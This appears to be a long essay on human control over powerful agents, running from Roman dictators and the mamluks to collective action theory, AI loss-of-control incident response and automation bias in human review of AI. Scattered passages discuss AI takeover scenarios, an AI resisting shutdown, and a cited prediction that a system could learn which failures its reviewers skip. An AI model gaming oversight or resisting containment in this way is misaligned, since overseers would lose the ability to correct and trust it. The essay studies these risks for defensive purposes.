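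The British Parliament took power back from the East India Company. The Company's directors and shareholders lived under British law, its charter came up for renewal, and in 1773 it needed a government loan to survive. Parliament used the loan and the charter renewals to tighten its supervision. It ended the Company's main trading monopolies in 1813 and 1833, and in 1858 it transferred the Company's Indian territories to the Crown, which left Indians still under foreign rule.

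### Power granted on purpose

For about three centuries, the Roman Republic occasionally gave one man, called a dictator, supreme command in an emergency. A consul appointed him, usually at the Senate's request, for a stated task and for at most six months. According to tradition, Cincinnatus rescued a trapped army in 458 BC and was back on his farm in about two weeks. The limit worked partly because a dictator's soldiers were citizens who wanted to go home and had little to gain by keeping him in office.

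The Romans stopped appointing dictators of this kind after 202 BC. When Sulla revived the office in 82 BC, he had already captured Rome with soldiers who expected land and money from him. His term had no fixed end, though he did resign. Julius Caesar took the title for life in 44 BC. By then only the dictator could decide to end a dictatorship, and Caesar's opponents removed him by killing him.

The German parliament passed the Enabling Act on 23 March 1933, by 444 votes to 94. The act let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, including laws that departed from the constitution. The police had already arrested many Communist deputies or driven them into hiding, and stormtroopers stood in the chamber, so the vote was not free. But Hitler also needed votes from the Catholic Centre Party, whose leaders hoped for guarantees for the Church in return.

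An expiry date on a grant of power protects people only if somebody outside the ruler's control can insist on it. On paper, Germany's Enabling Act of 1933 was to lapse after four years, and it protected the existence of parliament and the powers of the president. Within four months, the Nazis had made theirs the only legal party. The deputies who could have let the law expire were now Hitler's own, and they renewed it.

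Independent central banks show that a legislature can hand over a good deal of power and keep the means to take it back. Since the late 1990s the Bank of England, rather than politicians, has set interest rates, which affect almost every borrower in the country. The government still chooses the inflation target and, in extreme circumstances, can overrule the Bank for a limited time, subject to Parliament's approval. Parliament can also repeal the arrangement.

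These legal powers would also work in practice. The Bank has no army, plenty of outside economists can judge its decisions, and the Treasury could start setting rates again within days. A central bank that relied on AI would remain this easy to overrule only while there were economists who could do the job without AI. Power is harder to recover from the European Central Bank, because every member state would have to agree to change a treaty.

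Taking power back can also be a mistake. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, dismissed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021 while pressing for lower interest rates, and official inflation passed 80 percent in 2022. If an AI system did a job well, a legislature might likewise have good reasons not to overrule it, and its power to do so could fall out of use.

### Why the powerful make concessions

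The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain the spread of democracy largely by the fear of revolt. In a simplified version of their account, an elite makes a concession if

cost of the concession < *r* × *L*,

where *r* is the chance that a revolt would succeed and *L* is what the elite would lose if it did. If L is 100 and r is 0.3, the elite will accept any concession that costs it less than 30. If automated police and surveillance reduce r to 0.05, the limit falls to 5. An elite that would lose 20 by giving workers the vote would do so in the first case and refuse in the second. AI might also make the elite richer, so that it had more to lose, but L would have to rise to 600 to bring the limit back to 30.

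AI could also make some concessions cheaper. If machines produced food and housing at very low cost, keeping everyone comfortable might cost the elite only 3, and the elite would do it even with r at 0.05. Sharing decisions might still cost 20. The inequality therefore allows for a future in which people live well but have no say in decisions.

Acemoglu and Robinson also explain why a crowd might do better to demand votes than money. An elite that promises higher pay when it feels threatened can break that promise after the crowd goes home. The vote gives people a lasting way to enforce what they won. If r is about to fall for good, people should therefore use their leverage to gain a share in decisions, since an income that someone else can cancel may end once the threat that produced it has passed.

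Fear of revolt doesn't explain every concession. Parties have also extended the vote to gain supporters, and some politicians came to think it was right. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 after petitions and speeches, with no revolution in prospect. Nobody can measure r or L precisely, so the inequality is more useful for showing the direction of AI's effect than how large it would be.

### Promises that bind the ruler

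*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) uses the history of England to examine how a government can make promises that people believe. The early Stuart kings raised money through "forced loans", which lenders made under threat. In 1604–5 the Crown borrowed £111,891, nominally for one year, and still owed £20,363 in December 1609. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change its agreements, and judges no longer depended on the king. Government borrowing rose more than tenfold in nine years.

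Kings already had one reason to repay their lenders, which was that they might want to borrow again. An example with invented figures shows when that isn't enough. Suppose a king gains 100 by defaulting but loses loans worth 30 to him in every later year. If he values each year at 90 percent of the one before, the future loans are worth 270 to him now, and he repays. If he is fighting a war he may not survive, he might value each year at only half the one before. The future loans are then worth 30, and he defaults. He also defaults in peacetime if he finds another lender and borrowing from the old ones is worth only 5 a year, or 45 in total.

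Some medieval kings left their lenders alone while they had nowhere else to borrow, then seized the lenders' wealth when an alternative appeared. North and Weingast note that Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale, and that Philip IV of France seized the wealth of the Templars in similar circumstances.

North and Weingast conclude that a constitution has to be self-enforcing, meaning that the main parties still gain by keeping to it once the bargain is made. Parliament represented wealthy people, who had the motive and the power to hold the Crown to its word. Most labourers had no vote, and the settlement did much less for them. The rise in borrowing is also an imperfect measure of trust, because England was at war with France for most of those nine years and needed the money.

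A law that promised every citizen a share of the profits from AI would be like a loan to a king. The law's value to citizens would depend on whether they still had something that the government or the AI's owners needed and could not get elsewhere.

### Who removes autocrats

Autocrats who lose power by nonconstitutional means are usually removed by members of their own regimes. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Milan Svolik examined such cases between 1946 and 2008. Of the 303 autocrats whose fate he could establish, regime insiders removed 205, or 68 percent. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed the other 16.

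Totals vary with the definitions. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* cites one dataset with only about 145 irregular exits of leaders from 1945 to 2015, but coups still make up more than half of them.

The figures probably understate the public's influence. Some generals may have acted because they could see a revolt coming, and rulers who made concessions and stayed in office aren't counted. The figures also don't measure how often protest movements succeed. They do show how much an autocrat has to fear from the people who carry out his orders. Even Romania's Nicolae Ceaușescu, who is counted as the victim of an uprising, fell when the army refused to go on using force against the crowds. If AI did these people's work, an autocrat would no longer face his most dangerous opponents, and a small group could find it easier to stage a coup.

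Svolik also explains how some dictators escape this danger. A dictator's allies can threaten to overthrow him, but rebellion is risky, and they are rarely sure that any one grab for power justifies it. A dictator who takes a little power at a time may get away with each step until his allies can no longer stop him. Stalin began as first among equals and ended up able to have any Soviet official killed. Svolik expects this outcome to be rare but to occur repeatedly in all kinds of dictatorship. People who gave up decisions to AI one at a time would have the same difficulty deciding when to object.

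### What carries over to AI

Turanshah was the lawful sultan and the last Merovingian was the lawful king, but neither had any force that didn't depend on the servant he wanted to control. A company would be in much the same position, whatever its legal rights, if it used AI systems to supervise its other AI systems and employed nobody who could check either.

AI systems also differ from all of these servants, mostly in ways that make them more dangerous. The mamluks had to buy and train new boys in every generation, and their factions spent much of their energy fighting each other. People can copy an AI system in moments, and a million copies might all have the same aims, in which case the quarrels among insiders that bring down most autocrats might never start. AI systems don't grow old, either. Death has limited every tyranny by one person, as when a stroke ended Stalin's rule, but a bad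 AI ruler could stay in power indefinitely.

Training is the main advantage people have over past rulers. No Frankish king could shape his steward's wishes, test him in thousands of imaginary crises, and go back to an earlier version if he failed. The closest precedent is the mamluks, whose masters trained them from boyhood. This training made them loyal to al-Salih, but nobody had tested what they would do under an heir who threatened their position. Developers can test AI in many more situations, but not in one where people have actually lost the ability to stop it.

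Human usurpers have always needed the people they ruled. The mamluks lived off the harvests of Egyptian peasants, and the East India Company relied on Indian taxes and soldiers. Their rule could still be terrible. The Company kept collecting taxes in Bengal through the famine of 1769–70, which may have killed millions. Because AI systems might not need people at all, these cases are a better guide to how people lose control than to what would happen to them afterwards.

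### What famous cases leave out

Historians remember the mamluks because they seized power, and write much less about the many guards, stewards and trading companies that served for generations without trying to. Looking only at famous takeovers leaves out the cases in which the same arrangement turned out well, a mistake that Andersen and Ross criticise in the study of oil.

Suppose that rulers entrusted their safety to a powerful servant 1,000 times and that the servant seized power in 20 of those cases. The true rate would be 2 percent, but a book about only those 20 cases would make a takeover look certain. Nobody has made a count like this, so we can't use history to calculate the odds that a powerful servant will rebel. But even a low rate wouldn't be very reassuring if the arrangement were permanent. With a 2 percent risk in each reign, the chance of at least one takeover in twenty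 reigns is about 33 percent.

The Ottoman janissaries began as slave soldiers, much like the mamluks. Over the centuries they deposed and killed several sultans and blocked reforms of the army, but they never replaced the dynasty. Sultan Selim III tried to build a rival army and lost his throne for it. A later sultan, Mahmud II, spent years winning over officials and building up a loyal artillery corps before he moved against the janissaries in 1826, when he destroyed them in a single day's fighting in Istanbul.

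## When people can act together against a loss of control

Mahmud II could destroy the janissaries in a day because he had spent years ensuring that enough people would move against them at once. People who wanted to stop AI from taking over their decisions would need similar support, probably without a ruler to organise it. They would have to notice that they were losing control, know that others had noticed too, and roughly agree on what a company, a government or an AI system must not do. They would also need to control something the other side can't easily do without, and be able to endure the hardship that withholding it would cause them.

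The loan officers at our bank could fail at any of these points. They may all think that signing three hundred decisions a day is a sham, but if each believes the others are content, nobody will speak up. If they do talk, they may disagree about whether to limit the number to fifty or two hundred. If they agree on a limit, they can refuse to sign more, but this works only while the bank needs their signatures. Even then, an officer with a large mortgage may be afraid to risk the job.

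### Why people leave resistance to others

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why people who share an interest often fail to pursue it. Suppose a million office workers would each gain $5,000 from a law limiting automation, and joining the campaign costs $200. If everyone joins and the campaign wins, each worker is $4,800 better off. But if one more member raises the chance of winning by one in a million, joining adds only half a cent to that member's expected gain, so each worker does better by staying home and hoping the others win.

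Small groups have less of this problem. If a law would cost each of five AI companies $1 billion, a company that can cut the law's chances of passing by one percentage point saves $10 million on average. It therefore has reason to spend $5 million on lobbying even if the other four spend nothing. Olson's theory predicts that the industry will organise before the public does. Large groups can still organise by offering members benefits that outsiders don't get, such as strike pay or legal help, or by making membership compulsory.

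People march and strike more often than this arithmetic suggests, partly because many dislike pretending to accept what they hate. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, builds this into a model of revolution. As in Olson's theory, one person's choice hardly affects the outcome, so Kuran's citizens ignore the outcome when they choose a side in public. They weigh the rewards and punishments for taking each side, which depend on how many others have taken it, against the discomfort of hiding what they think. While the opposition looks small, most people who hate the government publicly support the government, and this keeps the opposition looking small. If a minor event makes the opposition look a little bigger, the people who most dislike hiding their views switch sides. Their switch makes it look bigger still, and others follow.

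Kuran uses the model to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone. In September 1977 a CIA study found that the Shah of Iran's position was very secure, but he fled sixteen months later. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately doubted in the spring of 1978 that it would succeed. That December, his aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out. Kuran later applied the model to Eastern Europe in 1989. According to *Now out of Never*, people there had hidden their dislike of their governments so well that they misled even themselves about whether an uprising could succeed.

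Most Americans tell pollsters they dislike AI, so they don't seem to be hiding it. Hidden opinions are more likely inside AI companies, where a worried researcher who speaks up may risk their career and valuable shares. Signing an open letter with many others is safer than speaking alone. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed one called *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. An employee who has doubts now knows that at least a thousand others share some of them. AI could also make it harder to know what people think. A government that used it to monitor private conversations would frighten people into silence, and a flood of fake accounts would make it difficult to tell how many real people objected.

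### How one person can stop a crowd from acting

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, gives each person a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before that person will. If ten people have thresholds from 0 to 9, one each, the person with threshold 0 acts alone, and then the person with threshold 1 joins. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have joined.

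If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still act, but nobody would join, and the protest would end with one participant. The average threshold would have risen only from 4.5 to 4.6.

Granovetter describes two crowds of 100 people, in which each person will riot once enough others have. In the first crowd, one person will riot alone, another will join after one person has, another after two, and so on, until everyone is rioting. The second crowd is the same except that the person who needed one other rioter now needs two, so only one person riots. Granovetter notes that a newspaper would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker, although the two are almost identical. For the same reason, the absence of large protests against AI is poor evidence that people are content with it.

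Thresholds depend on what people risk. Granovetter expects teachers without tenure to have higher strike thresholds than teachers with it, because a school can dismiss them more easily. A strike fund or a law protecting whistleblowers could therefore have a large effect even when it covers few people, if it lowers the threshold of the person who would otherwise refuse to act second.

Real people don't follow their thresholds so exactly. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) reran the model with a little randomness, making a person steadily more likely to join as participation approaches their threshold. In one version, a member of a 100-person crowd with a threshold of 2 who sees one person acting joins about 45 percent of the time, instead of never. Most of the fragility disappeared. Randomness could even start a protest in a group where everyone was willing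 to join but not to go first, and these effects were stronger in larger groups. The results come from simulations, but they suggest that a missing second person is a bigger problem for a ten-person safety team than for the public.

### Agreeing on a line

A crowd also has to agree on what it is objecting to. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats keeping rulers within limits as a coordination problem among citizens. In a simple version with invented numbers, a ruler can take 3 from either the farmers or the merchants. A group that resists loses 1, and resistance works only if both groups join in. When the ruler robs the farmers, the merchants save 1 this year by staying out. But if they expect to be robbed next, and expect the farmers to help them only if they help now, giving up 1 to avoid losing 3 leaves them better off. The farmers'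 choice also depends on the merchants, because if the farmers resist alone, they lose the 1 as well as the 3.

Both groups must also regard the same act as an abuse. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, argue that people who enforce rules together need a shared understanding of which acts are punishable. Constitutions can provide one. Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015), in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution*, say that a lasting constitution creates focal points, which are conspicuous limits on officials' power that help citizens act together when officials exceed them.

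Leeson and Suarez (2016), in *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta*, conclude from English history that a ruler's promise to limit his power lasts only if the limits are clear and public, the ruler and the citizens both gain from keeping the bargain, and it benefits every group needed for a successful rebellion. King John ignored the charter of 1215 within ninety days. It let twenty-five barons seize his castles if he broke it, which gave him little reason to accept it for long. Later versions dropped that clause, and the charter of 1225 lasted. By contrast, a charter that John had confirmed in 1201 protected only England's small Jewish community. Other groups gained nothing from it, so they had no reason to rebel when Edward I broke it and expelled the Jews in 1290.

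"Humans must stay in control of AI" is too vague to serve as such a line. A general and a peace campaigner could both endorse it and still disagree about whether any given weapon complies. Our loan officers would have done better with a rule that nobody signs more than forty loans a day, because anyone could count the signatures. Forty would be arbitrary, since the forty-first loan isn't much more dangerous than the fortieth. But people can unite more easily behind an arbitrary limit that everyone can see than behind a sophisticated one that only experts can apply.

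Leeson and Suarez's other conditions matter for AI too. A law that protected only illustrators or only radiologists would resemble the charter of 1201, because few other people would fight for it. A rule so strict that it would ruin any company that obeyed it might fail as the charter of 1215 did. A gradual loss of control, like the small steps by which Svolik's dictators gain power, gives people few obvious points at which to resist.

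### Strikes, soldiers and the size of the crowd

People who agree on a limit still need a way to enforce it. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win a territory's independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. The nonviolent campaigns were about four times as large on average, because far more people can stay away from work than can fight. A large and varied campaign is also likely to include friends and relatives of officials and soldiers. Perhaps people choose peaceful methods more often where the government is already weak, which would make those methods seem more effective than they are. Chenoweth and Stephan tried to account for this, but it is hard to rule out.

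Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign in the data had failed if at least 3.5 percent of the population took part in its largest event. In the United States, that would be about 12 million people. Chenoweth has since identified exceptions to this "3.5% rule" in Brunei in 1962 and in Bahrain in 2011, where Saudi troops arrived to support the monarchy. Most successful campaigns never reached 3.5 percent. The rule is also based on attempts to bring down governments or change borders, so it may be a poor guide to a campaign to regulate companies.

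Nonviolent campaigns have become much less successful recently. By Chenoweth's count, fewer than 34 percent of those in the 2010s succeeded, compared with less than a tenth of violent ones. The average nonviolent campaign also shrank, from a peak of 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 percent. Chenoweth thinks that organisers have relied too much on marches, which are easy to arrange on social media, and too little on strikes. Governments have also become better at surveillance and at dividing their opponents. The decline began well before today's AI, which could make it easier for governments to do both.

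The Shah of Iran and the Tsar of Russia both depended on people who could stop obeying them. Iran's oil workers went on strike in the autumn of 1978 and cut off much of the state's income by withholding their work, and in February 1979 the army declared itself neutral. Kuran notes that in Russia in early 1917, people thought a revolution was impossible without the army's cooperation, and widely believed the army was loyal to the Tsar. Then the soldiers stationed in the capital mutinied.

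Automation would remove much of this leverage. If workers produce 80 percent of a country's output, a strike by half of them would cut output by about 40 percent, which few governments could endure for long. If machines produce 90 percent, a strike by half of the remaining workers would cut it by 5 percent, and the government could wait out the strike. Human police may also hesitate to use force against a crowd that includes their relatives, but automated police would have no such ties. Factories would keep running even with twelve million people in the streets, though a protest of that size might still impress voters and politicians.

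Some workers would keep their leverage longer than others. The technicians who maintain power stations and data centres might be able to stop a highly automated economy with a small strike. A small group is easier to organise, as Olson would expect, but it is also easier to buy off or replace. In 1981 President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers, and supervisors and military controllers kept American planes flying.

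Workers therefore have a reason to use their leverage early. Hollywood's writers struck in 2023, while the studios still needed them, and after almost five months they won limits on how studios could use AI. During the strike, Justine Bateman, a member of both the writers' and the actors' unions, said, "This is the last time any of these unions will have leverage." In *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, Park and Tegmark (2023) think this sense of urgency probably helped the writers win.

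### How groups under threat are divided

Most workers have not reacted as the writers did. Park and Tegmark try to explain why people already threatened by AI get so little help from those it will threaten later. In their model, a "pro-human movement" wants AI to assist people instead of replacing them, and an "AI replacement movement" resists such limits.

The model begins with a series of battles, which could be lawsuits, strikes or votes. Each side may be split into several parts, and only one part fights at a time. The human side wins a battle with probability

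*p* = 1 / (1 + *sm*/*n*),

where *s* is the strength of the other side relative to the human side, *m* is the number of parts on the human side, and *n* is the number on the other side. A side that loses a battle loses ground, and it loses the war when it has no ground left. Being split has one advantage, because a side with more parts can afford more defeats. But each part is weaker, so it loses more often.

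The table shows the human side's chance of winning the war, calculated from Park and Tegmark's formula, when the other side is divided into two parts.

| Parts on the human side | Other side half as strong | Other side twice as strong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 33% |
| 2 | 80% | 20% |
| 4 | 67% | 6% |

Park and Tegmark prove that the human side does best by uniting completely whenever its opponent is strong enough. Being split in two helps the human side slightly against a weak opponent.

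In the next part of the model, the members decide whether to unite. Uniting costs each of them something now, victory would benefit them every year afterwards, and any member can veto the plan. Suppose uniting costs each member $500 and victory is worth $1,000 a year to each. A member who values each year's benefit at 90 percent of the previous year's counts the future benefits as worth $9,000 today. Against the stronger opponent, merging two parts into one raises the chance of winning from 20 to 33 percent. That increase is worth $1,200 to this member, which is more than the $500 cost, so the member agrees. A member who values each year's benefit at only half the previous year's counts the future benefits as worth $1,000 and the better odds as worth $133, and so vetoes the plan.

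Park and Tegmark call this weakness myopia, and they find four others with the same formula. Naive members underestimate what they could lose. For example, a lawyer who thinks AI will cost her only $100 a year values unity at $120 and leaves the artists to fight alone. "Collaborationist" members expect to gain if the other side wins, so they would refuse to unite even if it were free. Complacent members think their side will win anyway, and defeatist members think it will lose anyway. A defeatist who believes the other side is twenty times as strong expects unity to raise the chance of winning from about 0.2 to 0.9 percent, so he values it at only $59.

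Defeatism is the weakness most relevant to the dispute over handing control to AI. If enough people are as resigned as the lab employee in Teslo's essay, they have a reason not to try to prevent the handover, and their resignation helps bring it about. Campaigners who exaggerate the strength of AI companies to counter complacency could therefore make people defeatist instead.

Park and Tegmark cite digital artists as an example of waiting too long to act. In 2022 some artists organised against image generators, while others held back because they had heard that the threat was overhyped. A year later the generators were much better and many artists had lost work. Activists then had trouble finding lawyers for the artists' copyright claims. Park and Tegmark suggest that lawyers might join the activists once they see that AI threatens legal work too.

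The veto makes the model's members behave differently from Olson's free riders. A member who refuses to contribute stops the whole coalition, so each member's choice matters a great deal. In a real campaign, people are more tempted to stay at home because they expect the others to carry on, but the campaign can go ahead without everyone. Park and Tegmark's historical evidence, which includes Napoleon's first Italian campaign and the packaging industry's anti-litter advertising, illustrates the model but doesn't test it, because they don't count the cases in which a divided side won.

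### What an emergency response would need

If an AI system escaped control, officials might have only hours to act, far too little time to build a movement. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sets out what officials would have to do when regaining control is extremely costly but still possible.

People would first have to contain the system by cutting it off from what it needs to operate. AI depends on data centres, networks and electricity, and at a global scale also on robots and factories. For accidents, such as many AI systems reacting to each other faster than people can follow, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt trading when share prices plunge. For a system that deliberately resists people, Gruetzemacher recommends increasingly severe steps, from isolating particular machines to shutting down networks and, as a last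 resort, power. Officials would keep each step in place until they were confident it had worked.

People would have to remove the threat before restoring anything, since otherwise the AI system might start again. They would then have to restore supplies, services and lawful government. This could be extremely hard if officials had cut off power or networks over a wide area, because food, medicine and water depend on both.

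The damage from a shutdown could stop leaders from acting at all. For example, a network shutdown might do 100 units of damage, while waiting carries a 5 percent chance of a loss of 1,000. The expected loss from waiting is 50, so a leader who compares expected losses will wait. If food stores and backup systems reduce the damage from a shutdown to 40, the same leader will act. Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to prepare for the harm from their own emergency measures. This would also make the threat of a shutdown more believable to an AI that was considering a takeover. Preparation seems the easiest part of the plan to start now, since food stores are useful in many other disasters.

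Gruetzemacher's framework leaves out how officials would detect an incident and confirm it was real. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that it also lacks a discussion of international coordination, which would be essential if a system were running in several countries. Circuit-breakers also suit sudden failures better than slow ones. Gruetzemacher counts gradual disempowerment as a kind of accident, but the bank in our example never had a crisis that would have triggered a circuit-breaker.

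### Whether the warnings of 2026 united people

Many people hope that a frightening event will bring about the agreement that arguments haven't. The events of 2026 show how people and institutions responded to warnings, but none was a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, so they can't show whether a disaster would bring about that agreement.

The AI Security Institute responded fastest to the summer's incidents. It paused its riskiest tests and tightened its safeguards, which required nobody else's agreement. Companies and legislators had to deal with rivals and opponents, and moved more slowly. A British parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September, but Business Quarter reported in December that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wanted international principles first.

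In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety reported that month in *AISN #81* that public attention to AI risk had surged. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, though he judged current models low-risk. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit, calling OpenAI's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls. This looks a little like Kuran's model, in which one person speaking openly makes it easier for the next to do so, but each of them may have had other reasons.

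Company leaders also changed what they said. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. In November, he outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would let the government block risky training. It was still a proposal in early December, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called it "regulatory capture". Coxon's resignation may have hastened these changes, but the employees' letter had already asked for something similar in July.

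People who wanted regulation also disagreed about where to draw the line. The Next Web reported in October that when Politico published a draft bill Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already there. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Few members of the public could tell when a company had crossed that line, so it would be a poor focal point for protest. Because of the warnings, people had noticed the danger and knew that others had too, but they still had no agreed limit to defend.

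On 8 October the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. It is unclear whether this has led anyone to leave, since the best-known departures, Coxon's and Robinson's, came before it. Amodei gave the usual objection to leaving in a 2023 interview, where he said that if everyone of good conscience refused to build AI, only people who ignored such concerns would build it. Park and Tegmark quote this among remarks that could encourage defeatism. The objection is strongest when one person leaves and the company hires a replacement. If hundreds of key researchers left together, the company might have to slow down, but each of them would want to know that the others were going too. They may not have this leverage for long, because Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code.

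Opposition to data centres has had the most tangible results. Data Center Watch, which tracks local campaigns, counted $18 billion of American projects blocked and $46 billion delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, before the sharp rise in opposition that Annenberg found in 2026. Neighbours of a proposed data centre meet nearly all the conditions for resistance. They can see the plans, meet each other and make a simple demand that the project be refused. A permit hearing gives them leverage, and they need to give up only an evening to take part.

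But many of them worry about water, noise and electricity bills, and would be satisfied if the builder went elsewhere. In August 2025 Tucson's city council voted unanimously against bringing a huge data centre project into the city. The developer kept the site and went ahead with a revised plan just outside the city limits.

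## Human approval, divided authority and the ability to reverse decisions

Tucson's council could refuse a data centre before anyone had built it. Once an organisation is using an AI system, people need a way to reject the system's individual decisions, and laws and companies usually assign that task to a human reviewer. Laws and companies can also divide authority over AI among several bodies and preserve the ability to reverse decisions.

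### What European law asks of an overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act classes many systems used in hiring, education, policing, border control and consumer credit as high-risk. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, spot malfunctions, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. Overseers should also be aware of automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. If a system identifies people from a distance by their faces, two competent people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

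These requirements are close to the three-part test of control. The Act originally required most high-risk systems to comply by August 2026. *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* (McClune, 2026) says that most global companies now have until December 2027, and that nobody has told them exactly how to comply or who the overseer should be.

Article 14 also has gaps. The Act's list covers judging the creditworthiness of individuals, so our bank's loans to incorporated businesses might fall outside it. The Act also exempts AI used only for military or national security purposes, and most research and testing before a system goes on the market. Article 14 may therefore not require any human oversight when an AI company lets its models design their successors.

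### Why reviewers defer

A law can give people the power to overrule a machine, but they may not use it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, explain why they often don't. An agent produces plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them, and repeatedly asks for permission. After enough harmless requests, people stop reading. Seeing the system's answer first also pulls their judgment towards it. The person approving the requests is also often the one who wants the task finished.

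The AI system may also have made most of the choice before a person is asked to approve it. Tony Bader's *The autonomy paradox* (World Economic Forum, 2026) describes a recruiter who approves a shortlist but never sees the applicants the system left out. Even professional reviewers sometimes take shortcuts. McClune cites a 404 Media report that several contractors whom OpenAI paid to grade its models' answers lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading.

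Mitchell and colleagues mainly warn that "oversight degrades the overseer". The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described part of this in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which operators lose practice as the machine improves, but must still take over in the rare, difficult cases that need the most skill. Mitchell and colleagues add that tired reviewers may train the machine. If developers treat every approval as a sign of good work, a system can learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. It might even learn which failures its overseer is unlikely to check for. They don't test this prediction, but it is plausible and fits the thumbs-up ratings that users gave to Claude's more disempowering replies.

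### How many errors people catch

Experiments on automation bias measure how much worse people do when an automated aid fails. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Some had a computer that alerted them to most events but missed a few. Those students responded correctly to only 59 percent of the missed events, while students with no computer responded correctly to 97 percent of the same events.

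Expertise helps people resist wrong AI suggestions, but not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of which were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 80% | 20% |
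| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Most | 82% | 46% |

Better AI can make the remaining errors harder to catch, because people are bad at finding things they rarely see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when one picture in a hundred did. If one in every hundred decisions at our bank is a bad loan, an officer who signs three hundred a day would miss about one of the three bad loans at that rate, even if they looked properly at every file.

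These were laboratory tasks with modest stakes, and a surgeon or a general might concentrate harder. But the tasks were also short, whereas a real reviewer has to stay attentive for years.

Making people think before they accept an AI's advice can help. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared ordinary AI advice with designs that did this, for example by having people decide before they saw the AI's answer. Among 199 participants, those designs reduced reliance on wrong advice, but people liked them less. The jurors seem to have had the same idea when they were more lenient toward a radiologist who had read the scan before seeing the AI's flag.

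Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, as airports already do by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. A few planted errors are enough to expose a reviewer who approves without checking. If a bank adds five bad loans to an officer's files each week, an officer who catches half of all errors has only a 3 percent chance of catching all five. Planting errors also makes them more common, which should help reviewers stay alert if Wolfe and colleagues' result applies here. Other proposals include rotating staff, separating reviewers from anyone who gains by an approval, and having people regularly do the work without AI. Mitchell and colleagues admit that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse.

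They also answer the objection that people will get used to AI agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives people results to judge, while an agent takes actions that people must authorise, and its abilities may change faster than people can adapt.

Human review sometimes makes good decisions worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to improve results when people were better than the AI and to worsen them when the AI was better. As AI improves, a firm that measures only accuracy will therefore have more reason to remove the reviewer. People who want to keep the reviewer to maintain control will have to admit that doing so can reduce accuracy.

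### When oversight becomes an excuse

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that people mostly can't do the supervising the policies expect of them. It also argues that the promise of supervision makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial systems, since officials can answer criticism by pointing to the human who makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, that human also takes the blame for a system somebody else chose.

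Before an agency could use an algorithm for a decision, Green would require it to justify that choice and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case. Before adopting the arrangement at our bank, management would have to test whether officers can catch bad loans at three hundred files a day, which they presumably can't.

However, Green's evidence doesn't show that a weak reviewer is worse than none. The reviewer can still stop an obviously absurd decision, and keeping one means someone on staff still knows the work. Green's argument is strongest where officials would have rejected the system without the promise of a human check. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) also call for more than better supervision of some systems. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, they argue that the more control people cede to an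 agent, the greater the risks to people.

### Dividing authority

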